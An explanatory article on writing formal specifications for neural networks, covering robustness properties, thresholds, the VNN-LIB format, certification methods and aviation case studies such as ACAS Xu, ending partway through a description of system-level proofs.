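# Writing formal specifications for machine learning models: properties, thresholds, input ranges and what they mean to stakeholders

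## What a formal specification of a machine learning model states

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from data, whereas a programmer decides each step of ordinary software. To train a neural network, an engineer supplies examples and a procedure for adjusting the thousands or millions of numbers in a long chain of arithmetic. Engineers usually judge the model by running it on new examples and counting the mistakes. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves facts about programs, aims at a guarantee for every input of a certain kind, including those nobody has tried. A formal specification states what is to be proved. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) calls it "a precise, mathematical statement" of what the system should do.

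A formal specification can completely define what some programs must compute. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives the example of Alan Turing's 1949 proof that a short routine computes the factorial. Turing could prove this because the factorial has a mathematical definition. Recognising a cat in a photograph has no such definition, which is why people use machine learning for it. Developers can still write down some conditions that any acceptable model must meet. Software engineers call this a partial specification, and *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) recommends that research on specifying deep learning systems concentrate on it. A model that meets all of these conditions may still be wrong in other respects.

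Much of the interest in such conditions dates from the discovery of adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2014), found that changes to an image too small for a person to see could alter the answer of an otherwise accurate network. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), point out that robustness to such changes is itself a formal specification, and that a network cannot learn it from data alone because it concerns inputs outside the data set. In 2018 formal-methods researchers surveyed the kinds of specification then available for deep networks, arguing that verification is most meaningful when the specification is good.

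### Region, condition and threshold

Most specifications for neural networks have the same form. For a model f, it reads:

for every input x, if P(x) is true, then Q(f(x)) is true.

P is the precondition, which defines the input region, and Q is the postcondition, which the output must satisfy. To fill in the form, an author has to choose a property (the kind of behaviour wanted), the region over which the model must show it, and the thresholds, which are the numbers that fix how far the region extends and what the output may be.

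Take a controller for automatic braking, small enough to check by hand. Its inputs are a, the speed at which the car is closing on an obstacle, and b, the distance to the obstacle, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Its output y is the strength of the braking command:

y = ReLU(2a − b)

A rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common building block of neural networks, returns its input when that input is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the engineers want the braking command y to be at least 0.4 whenever a is in [0.4, 0.6] and b is in [0.1, 0.3]. Since y increases with a and decreases with b, its minimum in this region is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, at a = 0.4 and b = 0.3. This is above 0.4, so the property holds.

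If the range of a is widened to [0.3, 0.7], the same controller no longer meets the 0.4 threshold. The weakest command is now at a = 0.3 and b = 0.3, where y = 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The failing inputs take up about 3 per cent of the wider region, so a tester who drew twenty inputs from it at random would more often than not find no failures. But a single failing input violates a specification that begins "for every input".

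The output threshold matters just as much. If the engineers ask for 0.55 instead of 0.4, the controller fails on the original region too. Where the numbers come from doesn't affect whether a proof succeeds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the test problems in an annual contest between verification programs, and in one group of them a random generator picks the output bound. The regions also differ enormously in size, with one group covering camera movements of around a hundred-thousandth of a metre and another covering the entire state space of a control task.

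Specifications often define a region as every input within some distance of a reference input, as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any one coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm measures the straight-line distance. The original braking region is the square of points within 0.1 of a = 0.5, b = 0.2 in the ℓ∞ norm. Using the ℓ2 norm with the same 0.1 shrinks the square to the disc inside it, which raises the weakest braking command from 0.5 to about 0.58. At a threshold of 0.55, the controller would therefore fail under ℓ∞ and pass under ℓ2.

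The difference between norms grows with the number of inputs. Albarghouthi's example specification lets each of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit change by up to 0.1. An image at a corner of that region is an ℓ2 distance of 2.8 from the original, 28 times the stated radius. A radius therefore means little to a reader who does not know the norm.

### What a verifier returns

A verifier is a program that takes a model and a specification and tries to determine whether the model satisfies it. In the competition, each problem also has a time limit. The verifier may prove that the property holds, or it may find a counterexample, an input inside the region whose output breaks the condition, such as a = 0.3 and b = 0.3 in the widened braking region. Otherwise it stops without an answer because time has run out or its approximations are too coarse, which is not evidence against the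 model. Ladner and colleagues report that the leading verifier did not resolve 2,994 of 60,000 problems drawn from six image classifiers after 1,000 seconds each.

When the verifier proves the property, the model has a certificate, which is a guarantee that the property holds over the stated region. Some certificates come from the way a model is built and don't require a verifier. For example, the braking controller can never issue a negative command because ReLU never returns a negative number. A verifier's certificate covers one model, one region and one output condition. It no longer applies once developers retrain the model, and it doesn't cover inputs even slightly outside the region.

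It also depends on the verifier, which is software and has bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect result or reported a violation without supplying a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such case, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to output a proof whenever they declare that a property holds. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a separate, much simpler program can check such proofs, so users no longer have to trust the verifier itself.

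Many verifiers treat a network as a function on the real numbers, but the deployed network computes with finite precision and rounds its results. Cordeiro and colleagues cite work by Jia and Rinard, who found inputs that violate a property certified for real numbers when the network runs in floating-point arithmetic.

The competition has faced the same problem in its own rules. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance, but the 2026 organisers stopped allowing this for inputs because it changes the property being checked. For example, if the engineers required y ≥ 0.5 from the braking controller on the original region, the property would hold, with a minimum y of exactly 0.5. If the input a could fall from 0.4 to 0.3999, just outside that region, y would drop to 0.4998. One verifier could then prove the property while another refuted it,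 and the old rules could have counted both as correct.

### Writing it down: VNN-LIB

Verifiers need the specification as a file, and most of them share a format called VNN-LIB. The file holds only the query. The network sits in a second file, in a general exchange format called ONNX. The competition reads a query as the description of a counterexample, so the author has to turn the requirement around: first the region, then the opposite of the output condition. In version 2.0 of the format the braking requirement looks like this, apart from a line that gives the version number:

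```
(declare-network brake
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.4))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.6))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.1))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.3))
(assert (< Y[0] 0.4))
```

If some input makes all five assertions true, the query is satisfiable and that input is a counterexample. Otherwise, the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds. Newcomers can easily mistake a good result for a bad one, since "unsatisfiable" is the answer the engineers hope for.

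Five assertions are enough here because the controller has two inputs. VNN-LIB has no expression for "every pixel", so the author has to set a lower and an upper bound for each input separately. For an image data set with 792 inputs and ten classes, that means 1,584 bounds plus the output condition. Cordeiro and colleagues estimate that the full file for one such requirement takes "a couple of thousand lines", although the requirement fits on one line in mathematical notation. Authors generate files of this size with scripts. An error in the script changes what the verifier proves, and few people will read enough of the file to notice.

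The first version of VNN-LIB had other faults besides length. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists three: it had no formal grammar, so tools came to accept incompatible dialects; it didn't define exactly what a query meant; and a query could cover only one network, with one input and one output. Some researchers worked around the format's limits by moving part of the specification into the model. In one power-grid benchmark, the network itself includes the check on the physical constraints, because the format had no trigonometric functions. Others merged several networks into one file before verification, but Roy and colleagues object that the merged file is not what engineers deploy.

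Version 2.0 supplies the missing grammar and definitions. A query can now refer to several networks, or to values inside a network as well as its inputs and outputs. The word "real" in the braking query also has a precise meaning. By using it, the author accepts that the verifier may ignore rounding and that the result may therefore be wrong about the running code. According to *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, the new version also defines subsets of the language, because verifiers may support different parts of it.

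Adoption was quick, and every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition came with a version 2.0 file. But tools fell back on the old format when they met constructs they did not recognise. Files will probably stay long because the new version still refers to the elements of an input one at a time. Higher-level languages such as Vehicle and CAISAR let an author write a short specification, which a compiler then expands.

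### Three families of property

Cordeiro and colleagues divide the properties in use into three families. Geometric properties depend only on distances, not on what the data mean. The best known is local robustness, which requires a model's output to stay the same, or nearly the same, for all inputs near a given one. Hyperproperties must hold for every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in the data. For example, a network and its smaller replacement may be required to agree on every input. Domain-specific properties depend on what the inputs and outputs represent, and usually take the form of permitted intervals. Examples include the requirements for an aircraft collision-avoidance system that make up the field's oldest benchmark.

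The braking requirement is domain-specific, since 0.4 makes sense only to someone who knows what a, b and y measure. Not every property fits neatly into one family. Albarghouthi gives the example of a model that predicts house prices, which should not lower its estimate when the floor area increases. This requirement, called monotonicity, can range over all pairs of inputs, as a hyperproperty does, but whoever writes the specification must know about houses to require it for floor area.

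### When the proof is right and the specification is wrong

A verifier checks a model against its specification, so it can't detect that the specification fails to express what people wanted. Albarghouthi is among the researchers who consider specification harder than verification, because the hard part is asking the right questions. Even a specification for the braking controller, which has only two inputs, can be wrong in several ways.

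Suppose the engineers had specified y ≥ 0. Any controller that ends in a ReLU satisfies this whatever its weights, so the certificate would give no information about their controller. A typing error can have the same effect. If someone swaps the bounds, so that a must be at least 0.6 and at most 0.4, the region is empty. No input can satisfy the assertions, so the query is unsatisfiable and the verifier reports that the property holds, just as it would for a real success.

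A specification can also be impossible for any model to satisfy. For example, one engineer might require y ≥ 0.4 for a from 0.4 upwards, while another requires y ≤ 0.3 for a up to 0.4, with the same range of b. The two rules contradict each other at a = 0.4. Excluding 0.4 from the second rule does not help, because a network made of sums, multiplications and ReLUs is continuous, so its output cannot jump from 0.3 to 0.4 at that point. The verifier will return a counterexample for every candidate model. This looks like a fault in the model, so the team may retrain several times before checking the requirements.

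Albarghouthi describes a milder case, in which two image classifiers must agree on every possible input. They could do so, but it is very unlikely, and requiring it is pointless because most combinations of pixels are noise. He therefore limits the requirement to slightly altered versions of a chosen set of images.

A specification that some models can meet and others fail may still describe something other than what its writers intended, and this error is harder to notice. Input encoding can cause it. Cordeiro and colleagues discuss an input with two possible values, Yes and No, encoded as 0 and 1. Listing the permitted values one by one makes verification require much more computation as the number of categories grows, so specifications commonly use 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 instead. This range includes values such as 0.97, which represents neither Yes nor No. If the property fails only at such values,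 any counterexample describes a situation that cannot occur. If the property holds throughout the range, it also holds for Yes and No, but the model has had to meet a stricter requirement than intended.

The output condition can also fail to capture what the engineers want. A controller that outputs y = 1 for every input satisfies y ≥ 0.4 over any region, but the car never moves. The engineers wanted firm braking near obstacles and little braking otherwise, but they specified only the firm braking. They could also require y ≤ 0.1 whenever the closing speed is at most 0.1 and the distance is at least 0.8. The controller that always brakes fails this condition, while the original passes because 2a − b is negative throughout that region and the ReLU returns 0.

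## The view that models should be specified as stable around known inputs

The engineers could write a requirement for the braking controller because they knew what its inputs measured. Nobody can do the same for a model that detects pedestrians from thousands of brightness values, but developers have photographs that people have labelled. Many researchers therefore specify such a model by its local robustness around those photographs, meaning that if it recognises a pedestrian in one of them, it should still do so after any sufficiently small change to the pixels. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) says this property is popular because it remains well defined for images and text, where it is often impractical or even impossible to specify what the model should compute.

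Such a specification requires labelled examples, a norm and a radius, but no theory of the task. It assumes only that a small enough change to an input does not alter the right answer, which is hard to dispute for photographs when the change is too small to see. Ideally, any specification for images would cover exactly the inputs the model will meet in use, but in most cases nobody can define that set mathematically. This approach replaces it with the union of small regions around the training inputs, which Cordeiro and colleagues describe as the usual substitute.

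Such requirements could contradict each other if the regions around two differently labelled images overlapped. This does not happen at the usual radii for the test images in MNIST, a standard data set of handwritten digits. In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) measured the distance from each test image to its nearest neighbour. The closest pair is 0.33 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so regions with a radius of 0.1 do not overlap.

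### The formulas

For a classifier f and a known input x, local robustness is the following requirement:

for every input x′, if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then f(x′) = f(x).

Here x′ is any altered version of x, and f(x) is the class that the model assigns to x. The double bars denote the size of the change in the chosen norm, and ε is the perturbation radius, the largest change that the requirement covers.

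A regression model returns a number or a list of numbers, which will nearly always move a little when the input does. The output condition therefore needs a tolerance, δ:

for every input x′, if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ.

At a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the braking controller returns 0.8. Within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 from this input, its output ranges from 0.5 to 1.1, so the controller is locally robust there for δ = 0.3 but not for δ = 0.25.

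Both formulas compare the model's outputs only with each other. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, if the model mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post, a certificate guarantees only that it will make the same mistake for every nearby image. A classifier that answers "pedestrian" to everything is perfectly robust by this measure. Specification writers can require correctness at the known inputs by replacing f(x) with the correct label.

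The formula also works with measures of small change other than pixel differences. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) separates the definition of robustness into three parts: which altered inputs are admissible, how far they may lie from the original, and what change in the model's behaviour counts as a failure. For text, Brau and colleagues describe certificates whose radius is a number of edits to the input.

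### Checking a fixed radius

One way to obtain a guarantee is to choose a radius ε in advance and give it to a verifier along with the model and the input. Given enough time, a complete verifier will always determine whether the model is stable within that radius. An incomplete verifier uses faster approximations and may not reach an answer. Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method for it can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

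Developers usually want results for a whole test set, but most verifiers check one image at a time. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen group images for which the network performs similar calculations, and verify each group jointly from one of the network's middle layers onwards. If the joint proof fails, their program removes the image that seems to be responsible and checks it separately. On small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes, this reduced the average analysis time from 13 hours to 5. They insist on complete verification because they want to compare networks, and with an incomplete verifier a network may score lower only because the approximations suit it badly.

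### Computing a radius by randomized smoothing

The other way is to compute, for each input, a radius within which the answer cannot change. Randomized smoothing does this for any classifier, without examining its internal structure:

1. Add random noise to every pixel value of the image x. The noise follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the original classifier on the noisy copy and record its answer.
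3. Repeat this many times, and return the class with the most votes. This whole procedure is a new model, called the smoothed classifier.
4. From the votes, estimate p_A, the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning class, and p_B, the same probability for the runner-up.

The certified radius, in the ℓ2 norm, is then

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. Suppose σ is 0.5, 90 per cent of noisy copies receive the label "pedestrian" and the other 10 per cent receive "cyclist". Then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64, so no change to the input with an ℓ2 length below 0.64 can alter the smoothed classifier's answer.

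The formula works because shifting the image also shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it, and most of the old cloud still overlaps with the new one. A shift of length r can lower Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most r/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most the same amount. In the example, a shift of 0.64 is 1.28 standard deviations, which in the worst case ties the vote at 50 per cent for each class.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the method replaces p_A with a cautious estimate from the votes. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies vote for "pedestrian", p_A is at least about 0.89 with 99.9 per cent confidence. Assigning all the remaining probability to the runner-up gives a radius of 0.61. The number of copies also limits the radius. With σ = 0.5 and the same confidence, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of 0.75 with 100 copies and 1.6 with 10,000.

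These certificates therefore require thousands of runs of the model per image, and a small share of them may be wrong. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, put that share below 0.1 per cent in existing work. They consider even this too high for security-critical uses, though they are developing a rival method. They also note that the amount of computation has limited most evaluations to 1,000 test images or fewer. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, so an operator who deploys the original network without the voting has no certificate.

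### Lipschitz-bounded models

The alternative method limits how much the model's output can change for a given change in its input. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. For the braking controller in the ℓ2 norm, L is √5, or about 2.24. Changing the input by 0.1 therefore changes the braking command by at most 0.224, which gives the regression guarantee with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.224.

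A classifier usually computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest. If the constant for the scores is L, the certified ℓ2 radius is

(highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2).

The factor √2 allows for the worst case, in which one score falls while the other rises. With scores of 0.7 and 0.3 and L = 1, the radius is about 0.28. The calculation requires only one run of the model and no sampling.

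Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a valid L for the whole network, but for an ordinary network this L is usually so large that the radius is close to zero. Developers therefore build each layer with a constant of at most 1, for example by using weight matrices that rotate their input without stretching it. They also train the model to keep a wide gap between the top two scores. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. In an ordinary network, the winning class leads by 10.2, but moving the image a distance of about 0.07 can erase that lead. A Lipschitz-bounded network has a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

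The method does not yet suit every architecture. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, are built around attention layers, and the standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design for images. Bugs are also a risk, as they are with verifiers. Brau and colleagues cite Tobler and colleagues, who found exploitable errors in the published code of one such method. In one demonstration, that code certified a model as robust on 98.42 per cent of the MNIST test set at a radius of 1.58, although there were more adversarial examples within that distance than would be possible if that figure were correct.

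### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which it has a certificate at a stated radius. A model that always gives the same answer would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10, because it would be wrong on nine of the ten classes. Certified accuracy can understate robustness, since a model may be robust at an image that the method could not certify.

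Hu and colleagues report the following percentages for their best Lipschitz-bounded models. The percentages are higher than those of every earlier Lipschitz-bounded model in their comparison. Radii are measured in the ℓ2 norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Data set | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
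| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

These are small changes. A radius of 36/255 allows one colour value in a CIFAR-10 image to move by 36 of the 255 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values to move by about two thirds of a step each. At a radius of 1, which is customary in work on randomized smoothing, the best ImageNet model has a certified accuracy of 22.4 per cent, compared with the previous Lipschitz-bounded record of 14.2. Training for the larger radius reduced accuracy on unaltered images to 41.0 per cent, compared with 57.0 for the model in the table. Hu and colleagues do not compare these scores with those of randomized smoothing, whose guarantees are probabilistic.

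Supporters value certified accuracy because anyone can compare two methods on the same images at the same radius. But the ranking can depend on the radius. Among the CIFAR-10 models that Hu and colleagues trained or cited, counting only those trained without artificially generated images, an older design called AOL leads at 108/255, with 49.0 per cent. At 36/255 it scores 64.0 per cent, well behind the 73.2 per cent of their own larger model. The customary radii, which researchers mostly take from earlier papers, therefore affect which method looks best.

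### What the verification competition tests

Local robustness makes up a large part of the annual verification competition, but not all of it. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted 25 scored benchmarks, each a set of related problems, in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 edition had 30, with 3,618 problems in all.

In 2026, at least five of the 24 benchmarks in the main track required an image classifier to give the same answer when pixels change. Together they contained 663 of the track's 3,373 problems. One used vision transformers at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, another used traffic signs at five different radii, and a third allowed changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 values of an image. Other benchmarks required, for example, that a power-grid model respect physical limits or that a database component return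 larger estimates for larger inputs. Four benchmarks outside the main track, including one on adaptive cruise control, existed only in version 2.0 of the specification format.

The competition's results are a poor guide to how robust models are. For the vision transformers, the benchmark's organisers removed every image for which they could find an adversarial example and every image that a simple method could verify. This left hard problems for comparing verifiers. Ladner and colleagues also describe benchmarks that mix several kinds of property. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft components. Its robustness problems change between 2 and 16 inputs by 5 to 40 per cent, and it added monotonicity requirements and rules of the form "if the inputs lie in these ranges, the prediction must lie in that one".

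The competition is thus more varied than the research literature, which Alberti and colleagues describe as still centred on robustness.

### The objection that researchers chose what they could check

Alberti and colleagues trace the limits of the original VNN-LIB format to its designers' focus on local robustness. Critics can reasonably suspect that researchers chose this property because it needs only simple bounds and comparisons, which verifiers handle well. That convenience does not show that users of a pedestrian detector worry most about tiny, independent changes to pixels. Dreossi and colleagues wrote in 2019 that perturbations chosen without regard to context may not produce realistic inputs. Other critics argue that certificates of local robustness can give a false sense of security.

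Defenders of local robustness can accept much of this and still prefer a narrow property with a proof to a broad one without. Their best evidence is the record of defences that came without proofs. Brau and colleagues describe how researchers repeatedly propose a defence and show that it withstands the known attacks, only for others to weaken it with stronger or better-tuned ones. If the calculation behind a certificate at radius ε is sound, no future attack within that radius will succeed. Readers can also see how narrow the claim is, because it includes the norm and the radius. Robustness at the test images does not guarantee robustness at new ones, but Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen argue that it still helps designers to compare networks.

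This reply is strong when the only alternative is testing, as is usually the case for photographs. It is weaker when the inputs have a known meaning. The engineers at Collins Aerospace could state the range of predictions they expected from given sensor readings, and a verifier can try to prove that requirement just as it can try to prove robustness. For models of that kind, a verifier can try to prove other properties that are closer to what the engineers need than local robustness is.

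## The view that properties should be derived from engineering requirements

Supporters of this view want a model's formal specification to come from the process that engineers already use to write requirements for an aircraft's parts. The engineers start with what the whole aircraft must do, such as keep clear of other traffic, and work out what each part must do for that to happen. A property derived this way has a purpose outside the model, and a counterexample to it describes a situation that a pilot or a mechanic can recognise and judge.

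### Collision avoidance in ACAS Xu

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers calculated the best advice for each encounter in advance and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks that could replace the table and needed less than 3 megabytes in total. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used their new verifier to check ten properties of these networks. Cordeiro and colleagues count nine properties and credit them to the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software.

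Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks to use. Each network outputs a score for five advisories: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The best advisory is the one with the lowest score.

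Property 1 concerns an intruder that is distant and much slower than the aircraft carrying the system, known as the ownship. In that case, the score for "clear of conflict" must stay below a fixed threshold. Property 3 concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship, when "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. In their appendix, Katz and colleagues turn these sentences into ranges:

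| | Property 1 | Property 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder (feet) | at least 55,947.691 | 1,500 to 1,800 |
| Direction of the intruder from the ownship's nose (radians) | any | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Intruder's heading relative to the ownship's (radians) | any | at least 3.10 |
| Ownship's speed (feet per second) | at least 1,145 | at least 980 |
| Intruder's speed (feet per second) | at most 60 | at least 960 |
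| Condition on the score for "clear of conflict" | at most 1,500 | not the lowest |

Property 3 defines "directly ahead" as within 3.4 degrees of the nose on either side and between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away. It defines "moving towards" as a minimum speed for each aircraft and a heading almost exactly opposite to the ownship's. The original sentence mentions neither distance nor speed, and the limits on them make the property much narrower than the sentence. At the permitted speeds, the aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover the distance between them in less than a second. Even a strong turn, at 3 degrees per second, achieves little in that time. A proof of Property 3 therefore rules out one wrong answer at the last moment but does not cover the minute before that.

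The region covered by Property 3 is also tiny. Property 7 covers every direction and heading, distances up to 60,760 feet, and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. A tester who sampled inputs uniformly from those ranges would land in Property 3's region about once in 40 million attempts.

Some of the numbers have no obvious engineering meaning. The distance of 55,947.691 feet is more than ten miles and doesn't need to be specified to the nearest thousandth of a foot, so the figure looks like a by-product of converting between scales. The limit of 1,500 applies to a score, which has no physical unit.

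Reluplex proved Property 3 for all 42 networks to which it applies. It proved Property 1 for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score in the circumstances that Property 1 describes, and 35 of 36 networks violated it. The networks strongly favour the previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may continue to recommend one even when the intruder is far away. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, which means the requirement was stricter than it needed to be.

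Checking Property 8 gave the opposite result. When the previous advisory was weak left and the vertical separation is large, the network must either repeat that advisory or give "clear of conflict". The verifier found an encounter in which the network did neither and disagreed with the original table. The error was in the network, and Katz and colleagues planned to have it retrained. People could tell the two cases apart because each counterexample was an encounter between aircraft and they knew how the system was supposed to work.

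*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) reports a similar experience with a collision-avoidance network from Boeing. A verifier confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also showed an unintended behaviour: the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

### Bearings and aircraft parts

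Other engineering requirements concern the accuracy and consistency of a prediction. The Collins Aerospace network estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings, and ground crews use the estimate for maintenance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company studied the network in *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA, 2023). In *Benchmark*, Kirov and Rollini (2024) turned two of the requirements, stability and monotonicity, into properties that verifiers can check.

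Stability is essentially local robustness for regression, except that the author chooses which readings may be wrong and by what percentage. Monotonicity concerns the direction of a change. If x′ differs from x only because readings that indicate wear have increased, the estimate must not rise:

f(x′) ≤ f(x).

In the version for the verification competition, these increases are between 5 and 20 per cent of the starting point, while the disturbances for stability go up to 40 per cent. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, describe a script with an adjustable random seed that generates both kinds of property around individual inputs. The same percentages appear in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022). This wide range suits a benchmark, which needs both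 easy and hard problems, but a maintenance engineer would want to know how wrong a particular sensor can be.

Ideally, both requirements would hold for every possible set of readings. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) replaced these global requirements with local ones that apply only near the points in their test data. They combined a verifier with simulations that search for counterexamples, and report that the numerical results confirm that the method is applicable. EASA considers the demonstrations concrete evidence that formal methods can help check stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but it wants tools that can handle larger models.

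Such a proof covers only inputs near the recorded cases. Kirov and colleagues leave to future work how closely the local properties approximate the global ones. So although the property came from an engineering need, its input region came from a data set, as it does when the inputs are photographs.

Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) examined a network from Airbus that predicts the stress on an aircraft part from the loads acting on it. Engineers call such a network a surrogate model because it stands in for a slower simulation. The requirement was that the predictions should remain stable when the loads contain noise. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, writes it for a set of inputs X as follows:

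for every Z within 5 per cent of X, and for every output i, l_i(X) ≤ f_i(Z) ≤ u_i(X).

l_i and u_i are the lowest and highest acceptable values of output i. A verifier can check all outputs at once by calculating the largest amount by which any of them breaks a limit. If that amount is never above zero, the property holds. With separate limits, engineers can be stricter about predictions that are too low, which could hide a dangerous stress, than about those that are too high. A percentage describes noise poorly when a load is close to zero, because 5 per cent of zero is zero and a real sensor can still be wrong.

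### A gliding drone

Deriving properties can be difficult even for a network with six inputs. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, modelled a centimetre-scale drone based on the winged seed of the Javan cucumber. A small network steers the drone by shifting its centre of mass, and the drone should descend along a straight line. The requirement for the whole system is easy to state: from any starting state, the drone must, after some time, stay within a distance y* of the line forever.

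Neither of their tools could check this. Marabou, a verifier for neural networks, does not handle the differential equations that describe the flight, and CORA, which calculates the states a moving system can reach, does not handle unlimited time. Kessler and colleagues therefore wrote five properties for the network alone and a separate requirement for the first 20 seconds of flight.

Four of the five properties use y*. The table gives the value of y* at which verification succeeded under each of four training methods. One network had ordinary training and another had adversarial training, which penalises large reactions to small input changes. The other two methods, DL2 and Gödel logic, translate a property into a training objective, so the developers trained a separate network for each property they targeted.

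| Property | Ordinary | Adversarial | DL2 | Gödel logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the drone is at least y* above the line, the output is at least 0.187 (pitch down) | 46 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| 2. If it is at least y* below the line, the output is at most 0.187 (pitch up) | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 3. If it is within y* of the line at a medium pitch angle, the output is between 0.184 and 0.19 | failed | failed | – | – |
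| 4. If it is up to y* above the line, moving fast and pitching down quickly, the output is at most 0.187 (pitch up) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For Properties 1 and 2, a smaller y* is better because the guarantee then begins closer to the line. The drone's horizontal position ranges only from 0.48 to 41.7 in this study, so a guarantee that begins at a distance of 42 is nearly worthless. Kessler and colleagues also call the regions too wide to be useful in real applications. Special training improved the result for Property 1 but made no difference to Property 2.

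Kessler and colleagues report that Property 4 held for every value of y*, but it requires an output of at most 0.187 in some states where Property 1 requires at least 0.187. After adversarial training, Property 1 held at distances of 30 and above. If Property 4 held there too, either the network outputs exactly 0.187 in all the states that both properties cover, or the permitted inputs include no such states. In the second case, part of the success is vacuous, like the verifier's "proof" for the empty region in the braking example.

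Property 5 is local robustness around the training points. Kessler and colleagues wanted to limit the change in output to L times the change in input, but Marabou could not express this, so they used a fixed limit of L/ε, where ε is the perturbation radius. When both L and ε are 0.01, the intended limit at the edge of the region is 0.0001, while the substitute allows a change of 1. The threshold was therefore determined by the tool's limitations rather than the drone's requirements. At the strictest setting for which both networks have results, the ordinary network passed at 17.0 per cent of the training points and the adversarially trained one at 23.9 per cent.

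In the flight test with CORA, the adversarially trained network brought the drone to within 2 of the line after 20 seconds, and the ordinary network did not. This test did include the equations of motion, but it varied only the starting height and fixed the other five starting values.

### From the network to the whole system

Even if the drone's network always steered towards the line, someone would still have to prove that the drone stays near it. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the general structure of such a proof. Besides the network f, it involves an embedding function e, which turns things in the world into numbers, and an unembedding function u, which turns the network's numbers back into something meaningful, such as an advisory. Chaining the three gives u∘f∘e, which they call the solution. The solution is part of a larger program s. The proof then has three lemmas:

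1. Ξ(f). The network has the property Ξ, which concerns vectors of numbers.
2. For every g, if Ξ(g), then Φ(u∘g∘e). Any network with the property Ξ yields a solution with the property Φ, which concerns things in the world.
3. For every h, if Φ(h), then Ψ(s(h)). Any solution with the property Φ makes the whole program satisfy Ψ.

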